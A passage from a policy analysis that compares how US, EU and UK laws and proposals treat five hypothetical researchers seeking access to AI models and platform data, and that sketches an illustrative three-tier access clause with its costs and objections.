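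Developers would also struggle to follow such a rule without shutting out Americans, because account records include a payment card and a location but seldom citizenship. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality or withdraw the models from everyone, which may be why a restriction on foreign access led to a withdrawal.

American export rules already exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but the exemption does not cover access to the models they need for that research. Neither extraction bill directs the Commerce Department to create a licence exception for safety research. Congress could require one, perhaps covering universities in allied countries automatically and others after a review.

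The BLADE Act would also require a developer to get the government's permission before dealing with a sanctioned researcher. Suppose the government sanctioned the professor in Toronto, and the developer then read the paper on flattery, found it useful and invited the professor to test its next model. If the developer had authorised the original experiment, it would not have counted as an attack. After the sanctions, the developer's authorisation alone would not be enough to let the professor test the new model.

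## Five applicants under each rule

The American extraction bills reverse the usual order among the five applicants. The professor in the EU, who does well under most rules, could face sanctions for training a small model on a closed model's answers, while the unaffiliated American could not. The table compares the applicants under the main rules and proposals, ordered roughly from those that only protect a researcher to those that give access to a company's secrets. Each answer covers only the benefit the rule offers, which is often less than the five need for their study.

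| Rule and what it offers | Professor in the EU | Unaffiliated American | Indian nonprofit | Evaluation firm | Professor in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy: no federal hacking charges | Yes: good faith | Yes: good faith | Yes: good faith | Yes: good faith | Yes: good faith |
| US copyright exemption: bypassing access controls | Depends: developer's consent | Depends: developer's consent | Depends: developer's consent | Depends: developer's consent | Depends: developer's consent |
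| Belgian and Portuguese laws: no prosecution for finding flaws | Yes: conduct | Yes: conduct | Yes: conduct | Yes: conduct | Yes: conduct |
| Planned UK defence: scanning for flaws | No: no UK charter | No: no UK charter | No: no UK charter | Depends: chartered British staff | No: no UK charter |
| Proposed promise not to sue | Yes: conduct | Yes: conduct | Yes: conduct | Yes: conduct | Depends: country limits |
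| Proposed promise not to suspend accounts | Yes: known university | Depends: who reviews | Depends: track record | Depends: must count as a research body | Depends: country limits |
| US extraction bills: safety from sanctions | No: foreign | Yes: American | No: foreign | Depends: where it was formed | No: foreign |
| EU mining exception: copying works | Yes: university | No: no institution | Depends: EU law must apply | No: pays dividends | Depends: EU law must apply |
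| OpenAI's research credits | Yes: university | No: no institution | Yes: nonprofit research | Depends: must count as a research body | No: API not offered there |
| Digital Services Act: public data | Yes: meets the conditions | Depends: data security | Depends: data security | No: commercial interests | Depends: data security |
| Digital Services Act: non-public data | Yes, with a complete file | No, unless an institution hosts them | Depends: data transfer | No: commercial interests | Depends: transfer and state demands |
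| Anthropic's cyber programme: Mythos | Depends: evidence of security work | Lowest tier only | Depends: legal environment | Probably: suits testing firms | No: country limits |
| EU Code of Practice: models with the fewest safeguards | Depends: expertise | Depends: information security | Depends: information security | Yes: testing experience | Depends: developer's view of the risk |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly compliance audit | Unlikely alone | Unlikely alone | Depends: competence | Yes, without other financial ties | Unlikely alone |
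| FRONTIER Act: IVO licence | Subcontractor at most | Subcontractor at most | Depends: capacity | Depends: independence from industry | Subcontractor at most |

The evaluation firm has the most uneven results. It can't become a vetted researcher in the EU, but under the FRONTIER Act it could audit a developer's compliance and read documents that no vetted researcher is likely to see. The EU excludes commercial applicants because they could profit from viewing histories and internal experiments. An auditor could also profit from what it reads, but the American bill guards against that with confidentiality rules and a ban on financial interests.

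The Indian nonprofit's status qualifies it for OpenAI's credits but not for the EU's non-public data, even though it may meet the definition of a research organisation. The credits involve no personal data, so no transfer rule applies.

The "yes" for the professor in China under an American criminal policy is odd, given how Congress would treat the same person. But federal prosecutors are supposed to look at conduct, and the policy does not mention nationality. In practice, the professor would gain little from the policy, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

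No rule in force clearly covers every step of the five applicants' study. The EU Code comes closest for an evaluator the developer has accepted, because the developer promises not to retaliate. But training a small model on the answers may go beyond the testing that the promise protects.

### Danger, secrecy and the size of the class

Rules that give access to more dangerous or more secret material usually admit fewer people. Anyone acting in good faith can rely on the American charging policy, which gives them no access to anything. Under the Digital Services Act, independent researchers who can keep data secure can get public data, but only those affiliated with a research organisation can get non-public data. A licensed IVO could read a developer's unredacted records, but perhaps only a handful of organisations could get that licence.

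The EU mining exception does not fit the pattern. It lets researchers copy works they can already read, which poses little danger, yet it excludes individuals and most companies. It is this narrow to limit the cost to rightsholders. OpenAI's credits are also harmless, and OpenAI may restrict them simply because it has a limited number to give away.

The planned British defence is harder to justify because it would reserve low-risk scanning for a few chartered professionals. The extraction bills also depart from the pattern because they treat Toronto and Michigan differently, even though the same small model is no more dangerous in Toronto.

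Anthropic's cyber programme is open to more people than the EU's scheme for platform data. An individual with photo identification can apply to use one of the strongest hacking tools, while the EU would not let the same person see a platform's unpublished moderation statistics. Anthropic can admit more people because it monitors how they use the model and can cut them off within minutes, whereas a platform can't take back a file it has handed over. How many people qualify therefore seems to depend partly on whether whoever grants access can undo a mistake.

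### The National Science Foundation as gatekeeper

Developers have a stake in what researchers find, and regulators must defend each decision in court. A body independent of both might judge applicants more fairly. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities and nonprofits to judge applicants for account protection. Two proposals about social media would have given such a body a say over access to internal data.

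The American proposal, U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), contains the safe harbour that Klyman and colleagues wanted to extend to AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, would review each research proposal for scientific merit and decide what data it needed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator, would assess the privacy and security risks and set safeguards. The platform would then have to provide the data. The FTC would also enforce the Act, so only the scientific review would be separate from enforcement.

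The bill would require applicants to be affiliated with an American university or nonprofit. The NSF could not refuse them because of their national origin or political affiliation, so a Chinese citizen working in Michigan could qualify. None of the five applicants would qualify, because both professors work for foreign universities, the nonprofit is Indian, the American has no institution, and the firm is for-profit. The bill would also exclude anyone affiliated with a law enforcement or intelligence agency, as CDT Europe had wanted the EU to do.

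Approved researchers would have strong protection. A platform could cut them off only if it reasonably believed they had broken the safeguards, and the FTC would promptly review the cutoff. They could also sue a platform that withheld data. Rejected applicants would have much less protection. The bill lets a platform appeal an approval, on grounds such as a security risk, but gives researchers no matching appeal against a refusal. It also bars the courts from reviewing whether a project qualifies. An applicant who suspected political discrimination would have a formal right but no obvious way to enforce it.

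Scientific review has its own biases. In a small field, the people qualified to judge a proposal are often the applicant's rivals or friends. Reviewers also tend to reward new ideas, while much useful testing repeats an old experiment on a new model.

A separate, far more open part of the bill would protect "any person", including a journalist, from civil claims and criminal liability for collecting certain information from a platform to inform the public. They could use automated tools or research accounts if they took reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and did not materially burden the service. All five applicants could qualify. The bill fits the wider pattern, because its open part covers mostly public information and its restricted part covers internal data. Neither part would help much with frontier models, since the bill defines a platform as a service where people mainly interact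 with other users' content.

Congress has had several chances to pass the bill. Perrino (2023), in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, traces it to a 2021 draft and a first introduction in 2022. An early version covered only researchers affiliated with universities, according to a summary from the office of Senator Chris Coons, its main sponsor, and the bill has since added those affiliated with nonprofits. The 2023 bill lapsed, and Coons and Bill Cassidy reintroduced it on 1 December 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from Coons's office, lists Mozilla and the American Psychological Association among its supporters. The new version keeps the affiliation rule and the bar on judicial review, according to PRIA's summary,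 *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, which records no votes on the bill. This version will also lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

### The European intermediary

The European proposal came from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that studies disinformation. EDMO convened a working group of academics, civil society groups and executives from Meta, Twitter and Google. According to Tech Policy Press's *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*, the group saw a need for an independent body to vet researchers, review their proposals, assess risks and conduct ethical reviews. EDMO's *Creating an Independent Intermediary Body to Facilitate Platform Research* (2023) records that the members agreed unanimously. The companies may have liked the idea because the independent body would take the blame for admitting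 the wrong person.

According to EDMO, 16 people from platforms, universities and civil society began designing the body in May 2023. IDDP's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* (2023) describes an organisation that would assist researchers, platforms and third parties such as regulators. The organisation could have worked under either voluntary or compulsory access. UCD Centre for Digital Policy's *Submission to Call for Evidence* (2023) suggested that the body play a supporting role, helping national coordinators vet requests and writing guidelines and data documentation.

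EDMO also began piloting the vetting process in October 2023. Tromble and de Vreese (2024) concluded in *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* that an intermediary could make vetting significantly more efficient, but that its timelines had to be realistic and everyone involved would have a lot to learn. The coordinators have worked slowly, which supports both cautions.

The efficiency claim remains untested at scale. The Digital Services Act assigned vetting to national coordinators. The European Commission's later procedural rules let the coordinators consult experts but don't require it. EDMO Ireland had asked for a transparent body of independent experts with clear roles. The Commission could still create one, because the Act allows for "independent advisory mechanisms". However, no intermediary of the kind EDMO planned appears to have started work.

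EDMO's experience suggests that a third body needs its own legal powers. Without them, it can recommend an applicant, but a regulator must still check the application before ordering a company to release data. That adds a stage unless the regulator trusts the recommendation.

### Britain's unused power

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* already lets ministers require online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. Ministers may create an intermediary to run the system, provide for appeals, and charge fees to both applicants and companies. The Act counts research as independent if it is not carried out on behalf of a regulated service. Ministers could therefore admit a hobbyist, or the evaluation firm if no regulated service was paying for the study, but they could also choose to admit only academics.

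The online safety regulator set out the choices in Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025). The government could clarify what researchers may already do, make companies accredit researchers under a regulator's supervision, or give the job to an independent intermediary. Ofcom described three versions of the intermediary:

- It accredits researchers, who then get standard data from the company.
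- It also handles requests for specific datasets and negotiates alternatives when a company objects.
- It runs the system through which researchers reach the data, and may store the data itself.

Ofcom thought that no single model would meet every need. It doubted whether any existing authority had the skills to act as intermediary, and warned that schemes with high barriers to entry could exclude smaller organisations.

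The government has been slow to choose. In *Internet*, a minister's written answer of 30 March, Lloyd (2026) said that the government had not yet published a consultation on the regulations. In June, Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026), writing for a taskforce that the public funder Smart Data Research UK set up, complained in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* that there was still no implementation plan. They asked for a formal way for "accredited UK researchers" to request data. If ministers took those words literally, the professor in the EU and the professor in China would both be ineligible.

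The taskforce recommended a statutory intermediary in September, and Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026) says this body could help manage accreditation and secure access. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, explains that the taskforce wants the legal and governance foundations in place first. It also suggests a statutory safe harbour for scraping public data. Britain could therefore end up with the same division as the American bill, between legal protection that requires no vetting and data access for vetted researchers.

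Companies want more control over the vetted route. Project DisCo's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, warns that hostile states could get past the vetting and that careless researchers could send expensive requests in bulk. It argues that companies should be able to ask what the data is for and refuse requests that threaten trade secrets or are unrelated to online safety. The worry about hostile states is reasonable, but if a company can declare a request irrelevant, it again controls who gets access, and the intermediary loses much of its purpose.

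### An illustrative clause with three tiers

These proposals concern social media, but a drafter could adapt their mechanisms to frontier models. The clause below illustrates how those mechanisms might fit together. It is not a recommendation, and the time limits are invented.

1. Anyone may test a model that its developer offers to the public, including with automated and adversarial prompts. Nobody may sue or prosecute them for this if they aim to understand or report flaws, take reasonable care to avoid harm, and give the developer 90 days' notice before publishing a dangerous flaw. They may train a model on the answers in order to study the original, but may not sell it, release it or use it to build a competing model.
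2. Anyone may register their identity, accounts, dates and plan with an independent access body before they start. The body must register every complete form within five working days. The developer may not close a registered account while its owner follows the plan. If the developer sees an urgent danger, it may pause the account for three working days and must give reasons. Only the access body may extend the pause.
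3. Researchers need the access body's approval for non-public data, a model without its safeguards, or weights. The body considers their competence, security, independence from the developer and its competitors, and need for the access. An institution must take responsibility for them. Researchers without one may find a sponsor, and if a competent applicant can't, the body must sponsor them in its own secure facility.
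4. The body must decide on approval within 60 working days and give written reasons for a refusal. Applicants and developers may appeal to a panel that took no part in the decision.
5. This clause overrides contracts but not export controls or sanctions. It does not oblige a developer to serve a country that it does not already serve.

| Applicant | Legal shield for testing | Account protection | Non-public data or weights |
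|---|---|---|---|
| Professor in the EU | Yes | Yes, once registered | With approval |
| Unaffiliated American | Yes | Yes, once registered | With approval and a sponsor |
| Indian nonprofit | Yes | Yes, once registered | With approval, probably in the secure facility |
| Evaluation firm | Yes | Yes, once registered | Probably not, because of its clients |
| Professor in China | Only while working where the developer offers the model | Only while working where the developer offers the model | Very unlikely |

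Four of the five could complete the study under the first two paragraphs without asking anyone to judge the study's merits. They would have to keep the small model private, which would make the paper harder to check. The access body could help by storing a copy for other researchers to examine. The EU professor and the Indian nonprofit would still be at risk from the extraction bills if Congress passed them unchanged, because the clause does not override sanctions.

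The professor in China could run the study while visiting a university in the Netherlands but not at home. That would be a wrongful exclusion, since all five applicants are honest. A drafter could avoid it only by forcing developers to serve a country they have chosen not to serve, and the American government might forbid that service.

The evaluation firm loses the deepest access because of the independence condition. If OpenAI and Anthropic are its main clients, it depends on two companies that also compete with Google, so the access body should hesitate to show it internal records from any of the three. The firm, which is the most experienced applicant, would then have to rely on audits. The body could instead hire the firm with public funds, although one contract might not outweigh the rest of the firm's income.

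### Costs and objections

Registration would be cheap, since one employee could check 5,000 forms a year at 15 minutes each. Approval would cost far more per applicant. At 40 hours each, 300 applications a year would occupy about eight people full time, not counting appeals, and staff would have to be available quickly whenever a developer paused an account. The secure facility would probably cost more than all of these staff. A levy on developers could pay for it, as long as the developers had no say in the budget.

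The clause would also admit some dishonest people. A criminal could register a plausible plan and keep an account open until the developer noticed something urgent. Requiring researchers to list their accounts would deny protection to a network of thousands of false identities, but a company could still copy a lot through one registered account. The body would have to ask why a study of flattery needed a million long answers, so registration might become more demanding for large projects.

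Developers would object most to losing their discretion over accounts, which they can now suspend without having to explain why. They would probably also say that three working days is too short to investigate a sophisticated attack. Security agencies would object to any outsider handling weights, even in a locked room, because the harm from a single theft could be irreversible. A legislature that agreed with the agencies could remove weights from the third paragraph and leave the rest intact.

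Some researchers would also dislike the clause because registration would let a developer see who was about to criticise it, which matters to anyone who hopes to work there. The access body could withhold the researcher's name and share only the account details, but a developer can often identify an account's owner from the payment card. Universities might refuse to sponsor strangers for fear of liability, and the access body would then have to sponsor most unaffiliated applicants itself. If its facility had room for 20 people, any other applicants who qualified would have to wait.
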